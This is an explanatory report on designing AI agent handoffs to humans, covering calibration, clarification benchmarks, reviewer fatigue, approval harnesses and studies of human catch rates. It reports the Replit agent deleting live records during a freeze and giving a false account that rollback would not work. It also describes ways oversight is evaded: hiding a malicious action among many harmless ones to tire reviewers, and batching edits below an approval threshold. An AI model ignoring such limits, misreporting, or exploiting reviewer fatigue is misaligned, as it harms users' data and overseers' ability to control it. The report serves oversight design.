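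Training can improve the estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched how its tasks turned out. In text-based games, its stated confidence became a useful early warning of failure, and it did not become less successful at the tasks. However, the model mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, not which attempts at a given task would fail. A shop could use such a signal to send whole categories of complaints to clerks, but the signal would be much less useful for finding one bad refund in a category the agent usually handles well.

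Even a well-calibrated agent may not report its confidence precisely enough for expensive actions. With the $50,000 command, the agent would have to tell a 99.9% chance of being right from a 99.99% chance, because the good clerk's threshold lies between them. An agent that reports confidence in whole percentages can't do this, and at "99% sure" its risk of being wrong is about 70 times what the threshold allows. Failure also isn't the same as harm, since an agent can fail a task by giving up, or complete it but expose a customer's data.

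### Agents that ask about unclear instructions

Unclear instructions call for a different kind of handoff, in which the human supplies information the agent lacks, such as which of two orders the customer means. Asking is worthwhile when the agent's best guess is likely enough to be wrong and the resulting work would take enough effort to redo.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* uses the prompt to set when an agent must ask for clarification. The agent scores from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, separately from its confidence in the next action, and has to ask whenever the score reaches a set threshold. The separation matters because an agent can be sure how to issue a refund but not know which order to refund.

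*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether agents notice such gaps. It used 500 real software problems that people had judged to be clearly described, which a model then rewrote with much of the detail missing. The agents could question a simulated user, played by another model with the full description. When the prompt required them to ask, the agents solved up to 74% more of the vague problems than when they couldn't ask.

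Most agents did poorly when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. Half the problems in the experiment were clear and half were vague, so an agent that never asked would choose correctly half the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of three prompts and scored 50%. Llama 3.1 70B, when strongly urged to ask, did so for 93% of the clear problems. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 74% of the time with a neutral prompt and 89% with strong encouragement. With the neutral prompt, it failed to ask about 44% of the vague problems. When asking was compulsory, it asked about four questions per problem, compared with Qwen's six, because it explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. These models are now old, so the results are more useful for showing how agents go wrong than for measuring current ones.

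*Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a remedy in which one agent looks for missing information while another writes the code. On a vague version of the same set of problems, the pair solved 69.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. An agent may be more likely to miss such gaps when it is also writing code. The later *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this two-agent method still often misses necessary questions. CONTRA generates many possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones. On the paper's own benchmark, this approach beat the earlier methods with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5.

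*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding benchmark of whether agents ask for help at the right moment. It contains 300 software engineering and database query tasks, each with three to five pieces of essential information withheld. For example, a query might concern "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about information that was actually missing. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three tries.

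| Model | Queries, told everything | Queries, has to ask | Software, told everything | Software, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The scoring accounts for part of the collapse. An agent has to fill every gap to solve a task, so it can find most of them and still fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the query tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of tries. Given three tries per task, it would succeed at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual score. The GPT models found far fewer gaps, between 14% and 27%.

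The gap remained with newer models and harnesses, although specially written instructions narrowed it. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran the tasks in software that companies use, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, the agents rarely asked questions. Instructions written to encourage questions raised the share of tasks on which Codex asked from 7% to 53%, but raised Claude Code's share only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded to being told that it must ask or fail, while Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. A prompt that works for one agent may therefore help another only a little, or even make its results worse.

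An agent can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from a task and then supplied it at a chosen point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. Their reasoning starts from a simple bound. If W(0) is what the information is worth at the start, and K(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depended on it, then

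W(t) ≤ W(0)·(1 − K(t))

since the agent has already committed those actions. Missing goals should lose value fastest, because nearly everything the agent does depends on the goal.

On a set of short tool-using tasks, learning the goal helped agents most when it came early. Agents that never learned the goal solved 40% of the tasks at least once in three tries, and agents that knew it from the start solved 80%. Learning it a tenth of the way through gave 78%, but learning it 30% of the way through gave only 50%, and at 70% it no longer helped. These runs lasted 6 to 20 actions, so a tenth of the way through means the first or second action. Learning about missing data sources still helped somewhat until about halfway. Agents told about them near the end did worse than agents never told, 25% against 33%, perhaps because they disrupted finished work to fit the new information in. But in software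 tasks with a missing rule, supplying the rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%.

These results suggest that an agent often can't ask all its questions before it starts, because many gaps become visible only during the work. On the HiL-Bench queries, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps when it could read the task but not explore the database. The shop's agent could reasonably check what the customer wants at once, look up the order, and then ask about anything the order history doesn't settle before it moves any money.

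Models seem able to learn to ask good questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to find gaps without asking irrelevant questions. It solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one of the two types of task to the other. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge the value of a question. The agent asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and judched correctly in 84% of cases whether it needed to ask. In most of these experiments, though, the "human" is a program that answers at once and knows the answer, whereas a real person may be unavailable or may not know.

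### Learning to defer

All these triggers detect when the agent is in difficulty, but not whether a human would do better. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, trains a system to take both into account when choosing between acting and passing a case to a human.

The training data consist of past cases with the system's answer, the human's answer and the correct one. For each case, the system receives a penalty for its own error if it acts, or for the human's error plus a penalty for asking if it defers. Training minimizes the average penalty. Suppose the shop's agent and the clerks are each wrong about 30% of blurry photographs of broken lamps. On complaints from regular customers, the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the clerks, who know these people, 1%. A trigger based on the agent's uncertainty would send the photographs to the clerks. A system that had learned to defer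 would keep the photographs and send the regular customers' complaints, even though the agent is surer of those, because the clerks make fewer errors on them.

Turan notes that most of this research assumes that a human's error rate stays the same. A method called FALCON instead models how experts tire. Another, DeCCaF, keeps each person's error rate fixed but accounts for how serious different errors are and how many cases each person can handle.

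The method learns from correct answers, which are often unavailable for agents' decisions. A bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, but a shop may never learn that a refund was undeserved. Serious accidents are so rare that they provide few examples. If 0.014% of database commands are harmful, a record of 100,000 commands contains about 14 harmful ones. The training also goes out of date when the shop hires new clerks or switches to another model.

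### Why more handoffs can reduce safety

The decision rule treats d, the rate at which reviewers catch errors, as fixed. But if reviewers tire, each handoff lowers that rate for later ones, so a shop that asks its clerks to review every decision may end up less safe than one that asks them to review fewer.

Turan's model makes this precise. A guard, meaning a program that gives each of the 125 actions a risk score, sends everything above a threshold to a reviewer. In Turan's formula, the reviewer's catch rate on the ℓ-th review is

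d(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases, 60% by the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onward.

If the human reviewer never tires, the guard should send them almost every action. The guard couldn't reliably tell safe actions from dangerous ones in this difficult set, and Turan counts a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm. This recommendation changes if the reviewer gets tired.

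| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to pass on | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest policy sends the reviewer all but the lowest-scoring actions. Some of the unreviewed actions are dangerous, but the reviewer can give the rest more attention and so catches more dangerous actions overall.

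This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed that reviewers tire and chose the shape of the curve, and the benefit of fewer handoffs follows from that assumption. The formula leaves out breaks and shift changes and starts with a flawless reviewer, which no shop has, so a shop can't apply the exact percentages to its own clerks. The model does show that a catch rate that falls with workload is enough to make "ask about everything" the wrong policy, so a shop needs to find out how fast its own rate falls. It may not notice the decline without checking, because such overload can set in well before any visible failure, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

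Raising c brings fatigue back into the decision rule. Suppose one more review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points on each of 20 later cases, 0.1% of those cases are harmful, and each harmful one costs $50,000. The extra review then adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $20. This raises the cost of a handoff from $5 to $25, and the good clerk's threshold from 0.014% to about 0.064%.

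An attacker can exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with C = 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% kept the success rate at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. By 250, the two guards did equally badly, so a more selective guard doesn't prevent the attack but forces the attacker to add more harmless actions.

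### Relaxing approvals as a record builds up

The threshold for handing a decision to a human can change after launch. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that organisations decide which actions need a human decision based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". One of the Consensus's examples is OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

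The principle doesn't include a number, but we can estimate one from the decision rule and the 3/n bound on a clean record. To stop reviewing the $50,000 commands, the shop would want to show that p is below the good clerk's threshold of 0.014%, which takes about 21,000 consecutive harmless commands. At 50 commands a day, that would take 14 months, and the shop would probably have changed the model by then, which would put much of the record in doubt. For the $60 refunds, where the threshold is about 12%, 25 clean cases would be enough. The shop could reasonably relax approvals for small refunds within a day or two and keep requiring them for database commands as long as it runs the agent.

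The worse a reviewer is, the less evidence the shop needs to stop consulting them. It would need about 3,600 clean commands to show that the clerk with the 13.6% catch rate isn't worth consulting, but about 7,500 to show that the agent should run the commands at all, rather than have the harness refuse them.

Deciding what counts as a clean record is harder than doing the arithmetic. The record has to include every command the agent proposed, even those a clerk stopped, because those are the ones that would have done damage without the clerk. A long run of approvals isn't good evidence if the clerks approve nearly everything, so somebody has to review a random sample of approved commands, with enough time to judge each one properly. The sample has to come from the category whose approvals the shop wants to relax, because a thousand correct $60 refunds are little evidence that the agent can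 handle a database migration.

Random checks after the change can catch a decline, but slowly. If the good clerk still reviews one command in 20 and the agent starts to get 1% of its commands wrong, the clerk will stop the first bad one after 2,500 commands on average. By then the agent will have proposed about 25 bad commands. If each mistake costs $50,000, the shop should decide in advance what brings back full approval, such as a new model, a new tool or a single harmful command, rather than wait for random checks to show a trend.

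## How does a handoff work, step by step?

In an escalation, software outside the model holds the agent's proposed action, saves the state of the run and sends the decision to a suitable person. That person approves, edits or refuses the action, or takes over the work. The agent then resumes or stops, and the software logs every step.

Suppose a fire destroys a courier's van, and the courier tells an online shop that 412 parcels collected on 3 March are lost. The manager asks the agent to mark those orders as lost. Every evening another program refunds all orders with that status, at an average of $60 each, so the correct edit leads to $24,720 in refunds. The agent proposes a database command that sets every order collected on 3 March to "lost". But the shop used two couriers that day, so the command matches 1,912 orders. If it runs, the shop will also refund 1,500 customers whose parcels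 are still on their way, at a cost of $90,000.

### Holding the action

The shop's trigger is a rule that any edit of more than 50 orders needs approval. When the agent proposes the command, the harness counts the matching orders with a read-only query, without involving the model. It finds 1,912, so it doesn't run the command.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, describes two ways to set up a hold. A developer can mark a tool as always needing approval, or supply a function that reads the arguments of each call and decides whether it needs approval. The shop needs the function, because asking for approval of every edit to a single order would overwhelm its staff. In one OpenAI example, a support agent can decide to cancel an order, but the cancellation waits until a person approves it.

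*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives this job to a layer of software between the agents and everything they can reach. The layer allows a call, blocks it, cleans it (for instance, by removing personal data) or sends it to a human. Like the refund cap, it works only if the agent can't bypass it, for instance with a script that opens the database directly.

### Instructions and enforced stops

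Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had declared a freeze on all changes when the Replit agent he was using deleted the records of executives and more than 1,190 companies in July 2025. According to SaaStr, Lemkin gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze was only an instruction because Replit's software had no way to enforce it.

The agent could also write directly to the live data. The app used a single database for both development and real customers, which SaaStr had not realised. There was no permission check or hold to stop a bad command from changing the records.

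Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to that documentation. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked at empty query results. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

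Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, and a planning mode that changes nothing. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read the live database through a read-only copy but cannot change it. Even an agent that ignored eleven warnings could not delete the records. Some older apps may still use one database for both development and live use, so their owners need to check.

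The agent's work can still reach the live database when the owner publishes a new version of the app, because Replit then applies any changes the agent made to the development database's structure. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner test them on a copy, and waits for approval. If the agent renamed a column, the owner has to confirm the rename, or Replit deletes the column's data. The enforced stop protects the records from direct commands, but during publishing their safety depends on the owner understanding what they are asked to confirm.

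### Saving the run and choosing whom to ask

The right person may be unavailable when the request arrives, so the harness saves the run instead of keeping the agent waiting in memory. OpenAI's kit can store the state of a run and reload it after the decision. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes an open protocol in which the run ends at the pause and a new run begins with the person's answer. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offers approvals that can wait for months without an agent running.

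Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, says the software should save three things just before an action takes effect: the contents of the call, a checkpoint of the earlier state, and an idempotency token. The token is a unique label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the connection drops just after the database has made the edit, the harness can safely send the command again. Without the token, a repeated refund would pay the customer twice, though a repeated status change would do little harm.

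The request should go to someone with the authority to approve it and the skill to check it. A refund clerk may know the customers but not be allowed to edit orders in bulk. The manager is allowed to, but may not be able to read a database command and notice that it leaves out the courier. The shop therefore sends the request to a shift supervisor who has both the authority and the skill.

The Amazon Web Services guide *Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends separate triggers for passing work to another agent and passing it to a person. It treats choosing an agent with the right tools as routing, and choosing a person as a matter of judgment. With a single trigger, either people get too many routine tasks or automated routing handles too many high-stakes decisions.

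### What the request must contain

The supervisor needs six things to decide, and they should come from different places.

| Item | In the example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action and its arguments | The full command, which selects orders by collection date alone | The harness, copying the call |
| The target | The live order database, where 1,912 orders match | A read-only query by the harness |
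| What was authorised | The manager's request about 412 parcels from one courier | The manager's saved message |
| The evidence | The courier's email and list of parcel numbers | The original documents |
| The alternatives | Select one courier only, or use the status "delayed", which triggers no refund | The agent, or the shop's own rules |
| Whether the shop can undo it | Yes for the statuses, but not easily for refunds after this evening | A classification the developer made in advance |

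A supervisor who sees 1,912 beside 412 can spot the mistake without knowing much about databases. The approval request in OpenAI's kit includes details such as the agent's name, the tool and the arguments, but the shop's developer would have to add the count, the evidence and the rest. AWS recommends a fixed, versioned format for handoffs between agents so that the receiver can reject a malformed one. The shop could apply the same rule to requests sent to people and block any that lack a count.

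The agent's summary can't replace these items. It might read "Mark the 412 parcels lost in the van fire", which describes the task correctly but not the command. The misunderstanding that produced the wrong command can also produce a reassuring summary of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error when a participant used an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The harness should therefore show the command and its own count first, and label the agent's explanation as the agent's.

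### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tested whether a fixed format for handoffs reduces errors. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied end-of-shift handoffs by doctors in training on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The hospitals adopted a format called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The programme also included workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign.

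The researchers measured errors at each hospital for six months, allowed six months to introduce the programme, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched records and reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the programme was introduced. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

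| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Harm that did not result from an error | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed steady, which is some evidence that the patients had not simply become less ill.

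The study had no separate control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. The nurses who looked for errors also knew which period they were in. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handoffs improved at all of them. At one hospital the error rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would be about 17%. Because the hospitals introduced all the changes at once, Starmer and colleagues could not tell how much the format itself contributed.

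Later research found that better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports on 705 handoffs. Eight of nine handoff elements had improved 18 months after the programme began, but outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. These outcomes have many causes besides handoffs, so they are a less sensitive test of handoff quality than a count of errors.

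The comparison with agents is loose because the doctors had similar training, could question each other, and handed over whole patients rather than single decisions. A format can ensure that every heading is filled in, but an agent can still write something fluent and wrong. The receiver's synthesis may be the most useful part to copy. Before the approve button works, the shop could ask the supervisor to type how many orders she expects to change. If she types 412, the harness blocks a command that matches 1,912. The hospital study can't show how well this would work, but the check would take the supervisor only a few seconds.

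### Deciding, resuming and logging

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives the reviewer four choices: approve the tool call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond in place of the tool. The last choice is meant for tools that prompt the user for an answer. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the software treats the response as a successful result. If the supervisor responds "No, leave these orders alone", the agent receives her words as the result of a successful tool call and may continue as if the orders had changed.

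In the example, she adds the courier's name to the command. The harness counts again, finds 412 orders, and runs the corrected command. Tallam's design returns an edited action to the agent as if it had been the original, so the agent's later steps fit what happened. The shop might also add a note explaining the correction, since the agent could otherwise make the same mistake with the next courier.

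If she refuses, her reason affects what the agent does next. An agent that learns only that the edit was too large may split it into 39 batches of at most 50 orders, none of which would trigger a request. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, because splitting a large job is ordinary programming practice. The harness can prevent this by counting all the orders the agent edits during a run, just as a daily limit on refunds counts all payments.

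If she takes over, she runs the command herself, the harness cancels the pending one, and she leaves the agent a note of what she changed. If she decides the job should wait until the courier has checked its list, the agent stops.

Sometimes an approved action turns out to be wrong. Tallam's rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and compensates for each change the agent has made since. The shop can restore the old statuses this way, but it can't unsend an email. Tallam therefore classifies actions in advance by whether the organisation can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't reverse. In the shop, the edit is easiest to correct before the evening refunds.

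Luo and Leon-Garcia log the type of action, the agents involved, the arguments, the decision and the time it took. The shop should also save the request as the supervisor saw it, because otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether the supervisor saw the count. The log must also distinguish human approvals from automatic ones. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran each of three example applications 50 times with a script that approved every request. The runs showed that their software can pause and resume, but they didn't test whether a person would have made the right decisions.

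### Where handoffs go wrong

**Nobody answers.** The harness needs a time limit for each request and a rule for what to do when it expires. Tallam's definition of a pause lets the run resume after an optional time limit. That may suit a wait for an automated check, but for an approval, silence should count as refusal. Before the request expires, the harness can pass it to a second and then a third person. If each has an independent 80% chance of answering within 20 minutes, the chance that nobody answers within an hour is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This estimate doesn't hold at night, when all three are probably asleep, so the shop needs either someone on duty or an agent that can leave the job until morning.

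AWS warns that two agents may wait for each other indefinitely while every individual operation looks healthy. It recommends treating any wait beyond a set limit as a suspected deadlock and having software reassign the task, notify a person, or both.

**The situation can change during the wait.** If the supervisor answers after three hours and the courier has meanwhile found and delivered 60 of the parcels, the approved command still selects all 412 orders and would refund 60 customers who already have their lamps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's view of its software may already be out of date when it acts. Programmers call the resulting error a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, because something changes between the check and the action that relies on it.

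The remedy is to save the version of each order when the harness sends the request, and compare it with the current version before making the edit. The comparison and the edit must happen in one database transaction, or an order could change between them. Asking again after any change would be safe but tedious. If each order has a 0.1% chance of changing in an hour, the chance that at least one of 412 changes within three hours is

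1 − 0.999^(412 × 3) ≈ 71%

The harness can instead skip the changed orders and edit the rest, which the supervisor has already approved. This works for independent orders but not for a transfer between two accounts, where completing only half the action is worse than doing nothing. The approval should also have an expiry time, because the reasons for it may change even if the orders don't.

**An approval can cover a different action.** By default, OpenAI's kit limits an approval to one specific call. A developer can extend it to all later calls of the same tool in that run, so approving a status change might also let through a deletion made with the same tool. Luo and Leon-Garcia's layer can check whether an earlier approval already covers a new action, which reduces the number of approval prompts but requires a definition of "covers". Under the strictest definition, an approval covers a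 single call with the same tool, arguments and target, made before the approval expires. The harness can enforce this by storing a fingerprint of the approved command, since changing even one character of the command would produce a different fingerprint.

Approvals can also get mixed up when a person decides on several actions at once. LangChain's default mode matches decisions to actions by their order in the list. If the shop's screen sorts the requests by amount and sends the decisions back in that order, the approval for a small refund may be applied to a large one. LangChain also has a mode that pauses separately for each call, which avoids this problem.

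**Responsibility disappears between agents.** Suppose the support agent passes the edit to a database agent, which can change every order in the shop. A check that looks only at the database agent will find that it has permission. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad powers uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Tallam's remedy is to keep the whole chain of delegation and let authority only shrink along it. If Kᵢ is the set of things that the i-th member of the chain may do, then

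Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

In the shop, the manager may edit any order but gives the support agent authority only over the burnt van's 412 parcels. The database agent can then edit only those orders while it works on this task. The software would reject the original command before it reached the supervisor if someone had turned the manager's request into a limit that software can check. In Tallam's trials the shrinking rule always held, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system against a live agent benchmark.

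Even with limits on authority, it must be clear who follows up when something goes wrong. The simplest rule is to give each task one named owner, who keeps it until the next owner accepts it. Approval requests should appear where the owner will see them. When one agent runs inside another in OpenAI's kit, the inner agent's requests appear on the outer run, so the supervisor doesn't have to search for them.

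### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that puts most of this sequence into one interface. A lead agent directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It can also assign steps to the user, as another member of the team.

The user and the agent first agree on a plan. The agent lists the steps in ordinary language, and the user can rewrite, add or delete steps before pressing a button to accept. If the agent later needs a new plan, it asks for approval again. During the run, the user can pause the agent and take over its browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. The interface then reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes. The software periodically saves the state of the whole team so the user can return to a session later.

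Approval depends on whether an action can be undone. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always needs the user's approval to upload a file but never to scroll. Clicking a button might submit an order or open a menu, so a language model classifies each click to determine whether it needs approval.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of human help by simulating users with language models that had no tools. The tasks were 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. People score about 92% on it. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. Another ran on GPT-4o, but had a human-written plan for each task and instructions to guide the agent without revealing the answer.

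| Setup | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | None |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with a human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent seldom asked for help, but the simulated user also commented on plans before the work began and supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one. The simulated user with the human-written plan supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162. This setup solved about 35 more tasks than the agent alone, so the user's own answers could account for much of the gain. The simulated user also leaked the correct answer in up to 6% of the tasks that the agent answered itself.

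Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. That holds only if real users are as well informed and answer as reliably as the simulated one. The experiment also measured correct answers rather than prevented harm, so it is evidence for shared planning and asking for help, but not for action approval.

Twelve people tried the interface in hour-long sessions. Six thought that adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't need approval, while two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action, and three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested.

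## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

People usually don't catch a dangerous action when it is one request among many routine ones. In an experiment with more than a thousand testers, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command. People catch more harmful requests when such requests are common and the prompt shows what the action would lead to, but they still approve many of them.

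### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm.

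Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated checker, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic gives enough figures to calculate how many commands both the testers and the checker stopped.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

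If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the checker, the testers would have added only 6 refusals to the checker's 937. The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

Ordinary users of Claude Code seldom refuse a command either. They approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the agent's plans when asked to approve them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows it to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

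*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that was hard to judge, such as a request to run a setup script that didn't show what the script would do. The reports don't show how often automatic approval or unclear prompts lead to damage, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

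### What an approval rate reveals

Many users may well click through by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but that rate can't establish it. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%.

To know what an approval is worth, one needs the catch rate. If reviewers stop 13.6% of harmful commands and wrongly refuse 3% of good ones, the share of harmful commands among those they approve is

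0.001 × 0.864 / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.089%

Before review, 0.1% of commands were dangerous. Reviewers who caught 80% of these would reduce the dangerous share of approved commands to about 0.02%. But they would approve about 97% of all commands, and so would the reviewers who caught fewer, so a manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell the two groups apart.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Hospitals have a similar difficulty interpreting why doctors and nurses dismiss software warnings. They may be careless, or they may be correctly dismissing a duplicate message or a known exception. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore advises managers to look at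 response times, stated reasons and later harm as well as the rate of dismissals.

The 39% for plans is more encouraging, since it means users don't approve everything an agent proposes. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous step. Plans are also easier to judge than raw commands, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

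*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Careful code review can't make up for approving actions without scrutiny, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

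### How far the experiment reaches

With 1,053 testers, chance alone puts the human catch rate somewhere between about 11.5% and 15.7%. The larger doubts concern what the figure measures.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more closely, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect higher stakes to solve the problem. For six of the seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use of agents could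 lead people both to learn of problems and to review less closely, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Each tester also saw only one planted command. This keeps the test realistic, because a second one might have revealed the test, but it means the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so some of the fall may reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt rather than the effect of seeing fifty prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Since the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the experiment probably overstates how well people would catch subtle ones.

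Finally, the company was arguing for a change to its own product. In the same article, it announced that the automated checker would replace approval prompts by default for most subscribers. The programmer Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the checker still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

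Two studies from outside the company found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

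| Study | Reviewers of ordinary prompts | Harmful requests | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The people, actions and screens differed between the studies, so the table can't show what caused the gap. One likely cause is that harmful requests were common in the two smaller studies but rare in Anthropic's, as they would be in most real work.

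### Why people miss rare dangers

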